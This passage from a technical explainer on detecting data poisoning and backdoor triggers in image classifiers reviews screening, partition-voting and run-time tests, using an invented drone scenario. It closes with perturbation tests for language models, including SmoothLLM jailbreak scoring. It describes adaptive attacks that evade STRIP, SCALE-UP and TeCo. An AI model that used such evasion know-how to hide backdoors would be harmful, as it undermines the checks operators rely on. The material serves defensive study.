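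They tested eight backdoor attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training images. In most cases, almost every image in the two groups was sorted correctly. One of their methods then repairs the backdoored network by alternately making it unlearn the suspect images and relearn the clean ones. Another trains a new network that learns labels only from the clean group. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

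| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 92.5% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, repaired | 92.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, newly trained | 91.7% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100, backdoored | 74.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100, repaired | 73.4% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, newly trained | 67.8% | 0.1% |

These are good results for removing a backdoor, but they don't show that the method can detect whether a dataset is poisoned. The method always flags 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If 5,000 are poisoned, it misses at least half of them, though the ones it finds may be enough for the network to unlearn a single shortcut. If 500 are poisoned, at least 2,000 of the flagged images are clean, and if none are poisoned, all 2,500 are clean. A tester should therefore plot the FCT values before trusting the split. In Chen and colleagues' published plots, poisoned and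 clean images had clearly different distributions.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), which compared many attacks and defences, notes that methods of this type are likely to miss more poisoned images as their share of the training data rises, making the attack more successful. Screening also generally works less well when the share is very small, according to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

### Why high and low sensitivity can both be suspicious

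STRIP treats an image as suspicious if its label hardly changes when the tester lays other pictures over it, whereas Chen and colleagues do so if its label changes a lot. Other work is similarly divided. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) uses robustness to identify poisoned training images. According to *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023), poisoned images keep their labels when a tester multiplies their pixel values, but behave inconsistently under corruptions that clean images tolerate.

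Most of the disagreement arises because the changes affect the trigger differently. A bright patch in the corner is still visible under a half-transparent photograph and stays bright when all the pixel values rise, so the network keeps assigning the image to the target class. Rotation moves the patch and alters its pixels, so a network that learned its exact form may no longer respond to it.

Whether the tester measures features or labels also matters. For example, a hypothetical network has one feature that responds to trucks and another that responds to the trigger, and it outputs "bus" whenever the trigger feature is larger than the truck feature.

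| Image | Features before rotation | Features after rotation | FCT | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 1 | "truck" both times |
| Truck with trigger | 4, 10 | 3, 6 | 17 | "bus" both times |

Rotation weakened the trigger but did not disable it. The flip rate is zero for both images, but the shift is 17 times as large for the poisoned image by Chen and colleagues' measure.

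The drone classifier's trigger, an orange panel, has to work from any angle, so the attacker would have trained it to survive rotation. Rotating images with the panel might then change the model's response less than rotating clean ones. The method would classify those images as clean, and the repair step would train the backdoor into the model again. Because the agency doesn't know the trigger, it should try several transformations, including some that would probably preserve a trigger (brightening, blending) and some that would probably damage one (blur, heavy cropping). It should then inspect the images at both ends of each ranking.

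### Recovering the trigger from gradients

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, avoid having to choose a transformation. For each training image, they calculate the input gradient, the same gradient of the loss that PGD uses. They expect a poisoned image's gradient to be large where the trigger is, because the network relies on those pixels to override everything else. Their model of the gradients z for one class is:

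z = θμ + g

Here μ is the poison signal, θ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and g is random noise. A single gradient is too noisy to show the trigger, but μ is the same across images while the noise varies, so the direction in which the gradients vary most is μ. In the experiments, this direction looked like the real trigger. Projecting each image's gradient onto it gives a score near zero for clean images and further from zero for poisoned ones, and a standard clustering method then separates the two groups by score. The class whose two groups are most clearly separated is the likely target.

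Chan and Ong ran 18 experiments on CIFAR-10, half with a faint picture laid over the whole image and half with a single altered pixel. They identified the target class every time and found between 84% and 100% of the poisoned images, while flagging at most about 3% of the clean images in that class. They then added the recovered signal to images of the other classes, corrected the labels of the poisoned images and retrained for one pass. Accuracy on triggered images rose from below 17% to between 81% and 98%, and clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

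Every trigger in these experiments stayed in the same place. A panel that appeared in different positions would affect different pixels in each image, so the gradients would contain no single pattern to recover.

### Screening methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly compare features instead of perturbing inputs. *SCR* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) starts with 30 trusted images per class. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of the trusted images' features that is closest to the training image's features. It then subtracts this average, leaving a remainder that the trusted images don't account for. A large remainder may just mean that the photograph is unusual, so the method looks for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction.

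Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, using twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on Tiny ImageNet. Most of the attacks poisoned 1% to 5% of the images. The table gives averages for SCR and three of the other detectors. Confusion Training deliberately mislabels some clean images during training so the network learns little except the trigger. PSBD (2025) randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how predictions shift, and FLARE (2025) checks for abnormal activity across all layers.

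| Method | CIFAR-10: poisoned images found | CIFAR-10: clean images flagged | Tiny ImageNet: poisoned images found | Tiny ImageNet: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% | 2.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% | 2.8% | 87.0% | 1.2% |
| PSBD | 74.1% | 19.9% | 53.0% | 4.1% |
| FLARE | 41.3% | 10.3% | 33.3% | 0.3% |

The averages include complete failures. Confusion Training found every poisoned image in some CIFAR-10 attacks but none in two others. Each of the eight older detectors failed on at least one attack per dataset, so an agency that runs only one of them could easily pick a detector that fails on the attack it faces.

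SCR also removed nothing from the three datasets when they were clean, which Chen and colleagues' method can't do because its split is fixed. But if 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a false alarm rate of 2% means SCR would flag about 970 clean images along with the poisoned ones. Nearly all of these clean images would come from the target class, where they would make up about a fifth of the clean images. After retraining without the flagged images, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 0.5%, but accuracy on the target class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when only the poisoned images were removed.

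The trusted images have to be clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which one poisoned image among 100 references made a detector perform worse than random selection. Checking the images by eye is not enough, because in the same work 48 professional inspectors missed over 86% of the poisons that altered an image but kept its correct label. The agency could take references from its own flights, but if the training images came from a different camera, clean ones might look suspicious.

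### Poisoning without a trigger

Adding noise to the inputs reveals little about availability poisoning. A network trained on bad labels may misclassify many images, but its outputs may be as consistent under noise as those of a good network. If half the vans in the training set are labeled "truck", the network may classify a van as a truck at every noise level. The accuracy test catches this error without any added noise.

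Targeted poisoning is harder to find because it affects only a few chosen inputs. If one of them were among the agency's 2,000 test images, it would change accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Adding noise to the other 1,999 wouldn't reveal the attack, because noisy images of other vehicles aren't images of the targeted one. Adding noise to the targeted image may not reveal it either. The Bullseye Polytope attack surrounds its target, in feature space, with poisoned examples of the wrong class, so the target is well inside that class's region and small perturbations may not change the wrong label.

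Han and colleagues tested this attack and two others without triggers, using 500 poisoned images out of 50,000. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in at least 95% of trials, and the poisoned networks still scored about 94.6% on clean images. Their proposed defence, SAGE, needs a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. It compares every training image with these examples, using features learned from a separate dataset, and removes an image if its weighted similarity to the poisoned examples is at least as great as its similarity to the clean ones.

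Given 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every CIFAR-10 test and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. Attack success fell to 5% or less. On Tiny ImageNet, it found about half of the poisons, which still reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. It did less well against four clean-label backdoors, leaving success rates between 13% and 46%.

SAGE is difficult to apply because it requires two confirmed poisoned images. An agency with only a vague suspicion has none, and poisoned images from one attack may not resemble those from another. SAGE is more useful after an incident, when investigators have already traced part of the damage to particular images.

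### Retraining without a suspect source

An agency without confirmed poisoned examples can vary the training data instead of the inputs. NIST describes an early method of this kind, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests the effect of adding each example to the training set and excludes those that reduce accuracy. RONI suits availability poisoning but would miss most targeted and backdoor attacks, because they are designed to preserve accuracy.

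Removing a whole source at a time is more practical. Suppose, with invented figures, that five contractors supplied the drone images and the agency distrusts contractor C. It trains three groups of five networks, using different random seeds within each group:

| Training data | Networks that label one particular truck "tank" |
|---|---|
| All images | 5 of 5 |
| All images except contractor C's | 0 of 5 |
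| All images except an equal number chosen at random from each class | 5 of 5 |

The last group is a control, because removing any large set of images can change a network's behaviour. Yang and colleagues used a similar control, and attack success on CIFAR-10 was still 94% after they removed randomly chosen images.

In this example, contractor C's images cause the error, but this doesn't prove bad intent, since honest labelling mistakes would have the same effect. The split between the groups can also arise by chance. If five of ten networks get an image wrong for reasons unrelated to contractor C's images, there is still a 1 in 252 chance that all five are in the "all images" group. An agency that compares hundreds of borderline images should expect a few such splits, and should train a fresh set of networks to see which persist.

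The comparison reveals a targeted attack only if the agency checks the affected input. For backdoors, the networks trained without contractor C can also serve as the reference models that tests on finished networks usually lack. If "bus" needs an unusually small trigger only when C's images are in the training set, that is much better evidence of a backdoor than a published threshold could provide.

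### Voting across partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns the same idea into a guarantee. The method divides the training set into k separate parts, assigning each image to a part based only on its content, and trains one network on each part. The k networks then vote on every new image. Adding or deleting one training image changes only one part, so it can change only one vote.

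Let n be the winning class's votes and m a rival's. The number of additions and deletions that the result is certain to survive is:

r = (n − m − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the tester takes the smallest r over all the rivals. Suppose 11 networks vote on a drone image, with seven for "truck", three for "bus" and one for "tank" (invented figures). If "truck" wins ties, r is 2, because two changed votes could at most tie the count at five each, while a third could make "bus" win. If "bus" wins ties, r is 1. Altering an existing training image counts as a deletion and an addition, so an r of 2 covers just one altered image.

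The agency can calculate r from data that may already be poisoned. If the delivered data differ from the clean data by no more than r images, the vote is the same as it would have been with the clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers triggered images, provided that the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data.

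Accuracy falls because each network has so little data to learn from. The last column of the table gives the number of additions or deletions for which at least half of the test images are both correctly labelled and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
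| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A guarantee against nine changes is of little use against the CIFAR-10 attacks described above, which use 500 or more poisoned images. A better voting scheme may not help much, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, this method is already within a constant factor of the best possible when it uses the most data-efficient learner. Larger gains would have to come from networks that learn from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi show how much that matters with a variant that learns features from all the images without their labels. On CIFAR-10, it was 89.0% accurate with 1,000 parts and tolerated 392 changed labels, but it assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the images.

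The agency could also put each contractor's images in a separate part. A dishonest contractor would then control only one vote, however many images it poisoned, and the result of the seven-to-three vote would stay the same even if two of the 11 contractors were dishonest. Each contractor would have to supply enough images of every class, and the agency would need reliable records of who supplied what. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers only the new voting system, not the network the agency bought.

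### Which tests detect which poisoning

| Test | Availability poisoning | Targeted poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | Usually | Only if the test set includes a chosen input | No |
| Moderate noise on clean images | Adds little to accuracy | Very unlikely | Unreliable |
| Trigger search on the finished network | No | No | Often, if the trigger works on almost any image |
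| Transforming training images (Chen and colleagues) | Not designed for it | Unlikely, as there is no trigger to damage | Yes, if the transformation damages the trigger |
| Input gradients (Chan and Ong) | Not designed for it | Unlikely | Yes, for a fixed pattern |
| Comparison with clean references (SCR) | Not designed for it | Untested | Yes, if there is one target class |
| Comparison with confirmed poisons (SAGE) | Untested | Yes, if the examples match the attack | Partly |
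| Retraining without a source | Yes | Only if the tester checks a chosen input | With a trigger search on both networks |

Partition voting is not in the table because it limits the effect of poisoning without finding it.

Targeted poisoning has the weakest coverage, and NIST describes it as notoriously hard to defend against. NIST cites a proof that some attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs, such as trucks photographed in snow, cannot be defended against in general. Its advice relies partly on ordinary security measures, including access controls on the training data and records showing where each item came from and that nobody has altered it since. For the drone classifier, the agency would have to write those requirements into the contract before the supplier collects any images.

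## Testing inputs while the system is running

The tests on the finished network and on its training data can both miss a backdoor, so the agency may want to keep checking after it deploys the drone classifier. A run-time test has an advantage over these because the image it examines may contain the trigger. The system perturbs each incoming image several times, runs the altered copies through the network and uses the outputs to decide whether to trust the original image's label.

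### STRIP

STRIP looks for images whose labels are unusually hard to disturb. For each incoming image x, the system:

1. draws N images at random from a stored set of clean ones;
2. blends each of them with x, so that both pictures are partly visible;
3. runs the N blends through the network and collects the class probabilities;
4. calculates the average entropy of those probabilities, and flags x if the average is at or below a threshold.

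Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. If blend n has probability y_i for class i, the entropy of that prediction and the average for the image are:

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

H = (H_1 + … + H_N) / N

With ten classes, H ranges from 0, when every blend gives a single class 100%, to about 3.3, when every blend gives each class 10%. To use invented figures, if each blend of a clean truck image gives 50% for "truck", 30% for "bus" and 20% for "tank", H is about 1.5. If the truck carries the orange panel and each blend gives 99% for "bus" and 1% for "truck", H is about 0.08.

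The formula averages the uncertainty of each prediction and doesn't measure whether the predictions agree. If a network gave ten blends ten different labels, each with complete certainty, H would be zero and the system would flag the image even if it were clean. STRIP works because blending usually makes a network's predictions uncertain, so an overconfident network could produce many false alarms.

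Setting the threshold requires only clean images. The tester calculates the entropy, H, for a sample of them, assumes that the values follow a normal distribution and picks the percentile that matches an acceptable false alarm rate. For one CIFAR-10 network, Gao and colleagues measured a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The first percentile of that distribution is about 0.27, close to the threshold of 0.28 they used. The assumption fails for very low false alarm rates because entropy can't be negative. On MNIST, a rate of 0.05% would have required a threshold below zero.

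They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each case, with 100 blends per image.

| Dataset and trigger | Chosen false alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 3% | 0.75% |
| MNIST, small square | 1% | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart shape | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, two different triggers | 0.5% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | 0.5% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false alarm rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, but they report a miss rate of 1.85% for the square trigger on MNIST. Where a test found no misses in 2,000 images, the true miss rate could still be about 0.15%. STRIP also worked against a large, semi-transparent trigger that covered the whole image, and against ten triggers in one network. Some misses are harmless because the triggered image also fails to fool the classifier, as was true of most misses in one experiment.

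### Triggers that STRIP misses

STRIP works only if the trigger is effective whatever else is in the picture. A source-class-specific trigger works only on certain classes, so the orange panel might turn trucks into buses but have no effect on tanks. Blending a truck image with images of other vehicles can stop such a trigger from working. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind on CIFAR-10 and found that triggered and clean images still had visibly different entropy distributions. But they concluded that STRIP is ineffective against these triggers unless the defender already has some triggered images for comparison.

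Input-specific triggers, which differ from one image to the next, and warping triggers, which slightly bend the whole picture, are harder for STRIP to detect. Neither is a fixed pattern that stays recognisable under another photograph. In later experiments on CIFAR-10, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, measured STRIP's AUC for telling triggered images from clean ones. It was 0.475 on warping triggers and 0.498 on input-specific ones, no better than guessing.

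STRIP can do worse than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.283 for STRIP on another input-specific trigger, which means that the triggered images usually had higher entropy than the clean ones. The result also depends on the type of network, as STRIP had an AUC of 0.944 against the same attack on a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of image network.

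An adaptive attacker can also train the network so that clean and triggered images have similar entropies. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. They argue that the attack is easy to notice because the clean images' entropies rose from a mean of about 1.1 to above 3.0, close to the maximum. The agency should therefore check the entropies of its own clean images before it relies on STRIP. Gao and colleagues did not test an attacker who also kept the clean images' entropies normal.

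### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP needs only labels. The system multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at 1 and counts how often the label stays the same:

SPC(x) = (number of multipliers n for which f(n·x) = f(x)) / (number of multipliers)

A high scaled prediction consistency (SPC) suggests that an input contains a trigger, because many triggers survive brightening better than ordinary detail does. SCALE-UP can run without clean images, but if the tester has some from each class, it can use them to correct for classes whose clean images naturally keep the same prediction when brightened.

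Guo and colleagues compared the version without clean images with STRIP on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | AUC of STRIP | AUC of SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| Warping | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| Input-specific | 0.498 | 0.945 |

SCALE-UP detects patch triggers almost as well as STRIP and does far better on the triggers that defeat STRIP. Adding 100 clean images per class raised its average AUC only from 0.928 to 0.933. Guo and colleagues also prove that triggered images keep their label when scaled, but the proof treats the network as a simpler kind of model and assumes nearly as many poisoned training images as clean ones, so it explains the effect without guaranteeing it in a real network.

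With five multipliers, SPC can take only six values, so the agency has few thresholds to choose from. If, hypothetically, 4% of clean images kept their label at all five brightness levels, no useful threshold would bring the false alarm rate below 4%.

SCALE-UP relies on the trigger still working after the image is brightened, which might not be true of the drone classifier's trigger. Suppose the orange panel has red, green and blue values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying them by 3 and capping the results at 1 gives 1, 1 and 0, which is yellow. A network that learned to respond to any bright panel would still output "bus", but one that learned to respond only to orange might not, and SCALE-UP could then miss the panel.

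Guo and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the network so that the trigger loses its effect when the image is scaled. The AUC fell to 0.467. They respond that this training makes the trigger fragile, so random noise with a magnitude below 0.3 stops most of the attacks while hardly affecting the ordinary version of the attack. Adding noise would help only if the classifier still works with that much of it. In the earlier invented example, the drone classifier loses 11 points of accuracy at σ = 0.10, so the agency might be unable to use noise strong enough to disable the trigger.

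### Comparing one corruption with another

TeCo, the method of Liu and colleagues, assumes only that a trigger will survive some changes to the image much better than others, without assuming which ones. For each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, the system raises the severity from 1 to 5 and records the first level at which the incoming image's label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 levels, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger.

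As an invented example, suppose six corruptions change the label of a clean truck image at level 3, six at level 4 and three at level 5. The standard deviation of these levels is 0.75. For a truck with a trigger, nine corruptions might never change the label while the other six change it at level 1, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4.

Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks on five datasets and four network architectures. TeCo's AUC averaged 0.943 and varied much less across triggers than STRIP's. Its lowest AUC was 0.682, for a plain patch on a small CIFAR-10 network, where STRIP scored 0.736. Even with the best threshold for each attack on another CIFAR-10 network, TeCo flagged on average about 12% of clean images and missed about 4% of triggered ones. The agency couldn't choose those thresholds in practice, because finding them requires triggered images. With a fixed threshold of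 1 for every network and attack, TeCo was correct about 79% of the time.

TeCo's main weakness is that a model's robustness can also vary between corruptions on clean images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that aerial detectors can work well in rain and fail completely in low light. A classifier with a similar pattern would give clean images high TeCo scores. TeCo's assumption would also fail if a trigger were about as fragile as the vehicle itself under every corruption.

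Liu and colleagues tried to create such triggers by training the network to respond the same way to clean and triggered images once both were corrupted. For a patch trigger, TeCo's AUC fell from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the attack then also worked much less often or ruined the network's clean accuracy. An invisible input-specific trigger was more serious because TeCo's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59 while the trigger still worked 92% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only three points. Liu and colleagues note that this attack did not carry over to two other datasets, where the AUC stayed at about 0.91.

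### Swapping parts of images

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, exchange pieces between the incoming image and 30 clean ones. If the middle of the incoming image contains a trigger, pasting it into clean images should change their labels to the target class. If the trigger is in a corner, pasting the middle of a clean image over the incoming one should leave its label unchanged. The method uses five measures, all calculated from labels:

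- the share of clean images that take the incoming image's label when they receive its central region;
- the share of clean images that keep their own label when this happens;
- the share of clean regions that leave the incoming image's label unchanged when pasted into it;
- the share of clean regions that instead give the incoming image the label of the clean image they came from;
- the share of noisy copies of the incoming image that keep its label.

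The system repeats the first four measures with 16 region sizes and the last with 16 noise levels. For each measure, an anomaly detector trained on the 30 clean images scores how unusual the incoming image is, and a final detector combines the five scores. The system uses another 100 clean images to set the threshold.

Across 15 combinations of trigger and dataset, the AUC ranged from 0.924 to 0.992, detection rates from 87% to 100%, and false alarm rates from 0.8% to 11%. The method detected sunglasses and lipstick worn as triggers, and an attack whose target class depends on the true class. STRIP had an AUC of only 0.457 against that attack, because each blend can lead to a different wrong label.

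The weakest result was for a warping trigger on CIFAR-10, with 87% detection and 11% false alarms. Swapping regions hardly helps against a trigger spread over the whole image, so detection depends mostly on the noise measure. Without that measure, the AUC for this trigger was 0.508.

In tests on traffic signs with a warping trigger, mild noise changed the labels of triggered images more readily than those of clean ones. As the noise grew stronger, the triggered images increasingly returned to the label they had before noise was added. Strong noise may have been pushing predictions towards the target class, as in the experiments of Erichson and colleagues. An agency that tested at only one noise level could therefore see the opposite of what it expected.

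Fu and colleagues say that to break the method, an attacker would need a trigger that is spread over the image and about as resistant to noise as the ordinary features. They had not found a straightforward way to build one, but a failed attempt by someone who wanted to break the method would be stronger evidence that it is hard to do.

### Detecting evasion by simplifying the image

A backdoor detector may miss an evasion attack because an adversarial example contains no planted trigger. The example may even pass STRIP as clean if blending easily changes its label. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), tests directly for labels that change easily.

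The system makes two simplified copies of the incoming image. One has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other has been through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and so removes large changes to a few pixels. The network classifies the original and both copies, and the score is the largest difference between any two of the three sets of probabilities:

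score = max Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here p and q are the model's probabilities for two versions of the image. The score runs from 0 to 2. In an invented example, the model gives the original 90% for "bus", 8% for "truck" and 2% for "tank", and gives the smoothed copy 15%, 80% and 5%. The score is 0.75 + 0.72 + 0.03 = 1.5, which would be a strong sign of an attack.

In tests against 11 kinds of attack, the combined detector found 98% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. None of the attackers knew about the defence.

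He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked it with full knowledge of the method. They first looked for adversarial examples that would remain wrong after squeezing, using up to 100 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded for every image:

| Defence | Average length of perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.214 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 pixels | 0.205 |
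| Colour reduced to 3 bits (eight levels) | 0.945 |

The median filter gave no protection. Reducing the colours forced the attacker to use a perturbation more than four times as large overall, but spread evenly, it would change each pixel value by only about four steps out of 255. Warren He and colleagues then attacked the combined detector and concluded that it was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks at stronger settings also got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

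Xu and colleagues concede that an adaptive attack could succeed, but argue that squeezing makes the attacker's task considerably more complicated. The colour result gives that claim some support. Feature squeezing may be worth running against opponents who reuse published attacks unchanged, but the agency shouldn't count on it against anyone who has studied the system.

### Why most alarms are false

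In a hypothetical example, one drone image in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a run-time test flags 95% of triggered images and 1% of clean ones. In a million images, 100 contain the trigger, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images, so only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real.

If π is the share of images with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

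πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Improving d from 95% to 100% would barely change the result. Almost everything depends on f:

| False alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 images | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,200 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

The AUC is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will be usable in the field. It averages over all thresholds, but the agency can use only the few with very low false alarm rates. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 may find nearly all or hardly any of the triggered images at a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

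The agency would need to test about 30,000 independent clean images without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, according to the statistical rule of three. Gao and colleagues used 2,000.

The example also favors the test by assuming that the classifier has a backdoor. If only one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor, as in the earlier invented example, the chance that the first alarm is real falls to about one in 10,500.

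Combining alarms can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. If the agency acted only when three images of a vehicle in a row raised an alarm, that share would be about 99%, assuming the errors were independent. In practice the errors will be correlated, because whatever made the first image of a clean truck look suspicious is probably still there in the next. Using images from different angles, or adding a second test with a different perturbation, would reduce this correlation.

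The predicted class can also help reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor with one target class produces alarms that all have the same label. If the drones normally produce about ten false alarms a day for each class, a day with 40 for "bus" is worth investigating, even though a single alarm is usually false. The agency needs a separate baseline for each class, since Guo and colleagues found that clean images of some classes are naturally more stable than others.

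### Computing cost and delay

Every perturbed copy needs another run of the network. The last column of the table assumes that the drone's computer takes 20 milliseconds per run and can handle only one copy at a time (invented figures).

| Method | Outputs needed | Clean images needed | Extra runs per image | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Probabilities | To set the threshold | 2 | 0.04 s |
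| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or some per class | 5 | 0.1 s |
| STRIP | Probabilities | For blending and the threshold | 10 to 100 | 0.2 to 2 s |
| TeCo | Labels | None, though they help set the threshold | 15 to 75 | 0.3 to 1.5 s |
| Fu and colleagues | Labels | 130 | 1,440 | 29 s |

The count for the last method comes from its 16 region sizes, pasted in both directions, and 16 noise levels, each with 30 clean images. TeCo can stop testing a corruption as soon as the label changes, so the amount of computation it needs varies between images. Creating the corrupted copies also takes time.

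Graphics processors can shorten the delay considerably by running many copies at once. Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP slowed classification by only about 5% when they ran all the copies together. For a traffic-sign network, Gao and colleagues needed 6.1 milliseconds to create and classify ten blends, compared with 4.6 milliseconds to classify the original image alone. Ten blends were enough to separate clean and triggered images completely in that case. When no triggered images are available, Gao and colleagues suggest increasing N until the spread of the clean entropies stops changing much. A small drone may have no spare computing capacity, however, and the extra runs use its battery.

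The agency could reduce the computation by testing only images that somebody is about to act on. It could also run SCALE-UP on every image and a slower test only on those that SCALE-UP flags. This would remove many false alarms, but any trigger that SCALE-UP misses would never reach the second test. Slow methods may be more useful on the ground, where the agency can check a day's recordings overnight. They could then reveal a backdoor before the next flight, but too late for the decisions made during the last one.

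Designers also have to decide whether to show the operator the label before the test finishes. If they show it immediately, the operator may act on a wrong label before the warning arrives, but waiting for the test delays every correct label too.

### What the system should do on an alarm

Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could warn its user or take a fail-safe action, such as returning an autonomous drone to its base. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a drone that returned at every alarm would rarely finish a flight. An opponent could also force drones to return by displaying objects that set off the detector, without having to fool the classifier.

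Fu and colleagues propose rejecting the suspicious image and continuing to use the network. This lowers accuracy even if nobody has tampered with the network. On a clean MNIST network, their filter reduced accuracy from 98.95% to 95.86%, because the rejected images no longer received a correct answer. Rejection can also help the attacker. If the orange panel is meant to hide a truck, silently dropping every image of that truck hides it as well as labeling it "bus" would.

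A better first response is to withhold the label, mark the image as unclassified and show it to the operator. Most of these attacks fool the network but not a person, so an operator with a clear picture would see a truck even if the panel didn't look suspicious. Haze or distance may leave the operator unsure, in which case the drone could take another image from a different angle. People stop paying attention to alarms that are nearly always false, so the agency should set the threshold partly by how many images an operator can properly review in an hour. To estimate how many triggered images that threshold would miss, the agency must run trials with planted backdoors.

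The agency needs stronger evidence before taking more drastic steps, such as withdrawing a model. Investigators could cut the panel out of a flagged image, paste it onto clean images of other vehicles and count how many the model then labels "bus". They should repeat this with ordinary objects of the same size, since any large patch may change some labels. If the panel changes most of the labels to "bus" and the other objects do not, the agency should replace the model on every drone that carries it with one it has already tested. This result would not prove that the supplier planted the trigger, because the trigger could have arisen naturally during training.

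## Perturbation tests for language models

A tester can add a little noise to every pixel of a drone image, but text has no equivalent. The smallest edit to text is one character, and that can turn "now" into "not". Testing a language model therefore requires different perturbations. If the model writes free text, the tester also needs a different way to measure whether its output has changed.

Suppose the agency also buys a language model that reads patrol reports, writes a short assessment of each and recommends whether an analyst should read the report urgently. This model and all figures about it are invented.

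### Changing words instead of pixels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a word vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A tester can change the characters, the words, the whole sentence or the vectors. The examples start from the sentence "Two trucks crossed the bridge at dawn".

| Perturbation | Example | Main difficulty |
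|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | "Two trucks crossed the br#dge at dawn" | Can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens |
| Deleted or substituted words | "Two trucks crossed the at dawn" | Can remove a fact that the answer depends on |
| Paraphrase | "At first light, a pair of lorries went over the bridge" | Somebody has to check that the meaning is the same |
| Noise in the word vectors | None, because the result may match no real text | Requires the model's weights |

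Testers usually measure the size of a text perturbation by the share of characters or words changed, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "no" from "no weapons seen" reverses its meaning. As in metamorphic testing, the tester has to know whether and how the edit should change the right answer.

Adding noise to the word vectors is the closest equivalent to the σ test for images. But an attacker who can only send text may be unable to produce the vectors that caused an error.

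### Measuring a change in meaning

The flip rate works for a model that sorts text into fixed classes. But two free-text answers can share hardly any words and still mean the same thing, so testers usually reduce each answer to something they can count. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. They scored each answer 1 if it was objectionable and 0 if it was not. To decide, testers can check for a fixed phrase or use the judgment of a trained classifier, another language model or a person. For the patrol reports, the agency could record the recommendation and check whether the assessment contains the main facts.

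Mistakes by the judge can look like effects of the perturbation. When Robey and colleagues altered prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several automatic judges are known to misclassify such replies as successful jailbreaks, so heavier editing sometimes appeared to help the attacker. Testers should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some on badly garbled prompts.

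### Three early tests for text classifiers

STRIP-ViTA, ONION and RAP, published between 2019 and 2021, look for triggers in the inputs of text classifiers.

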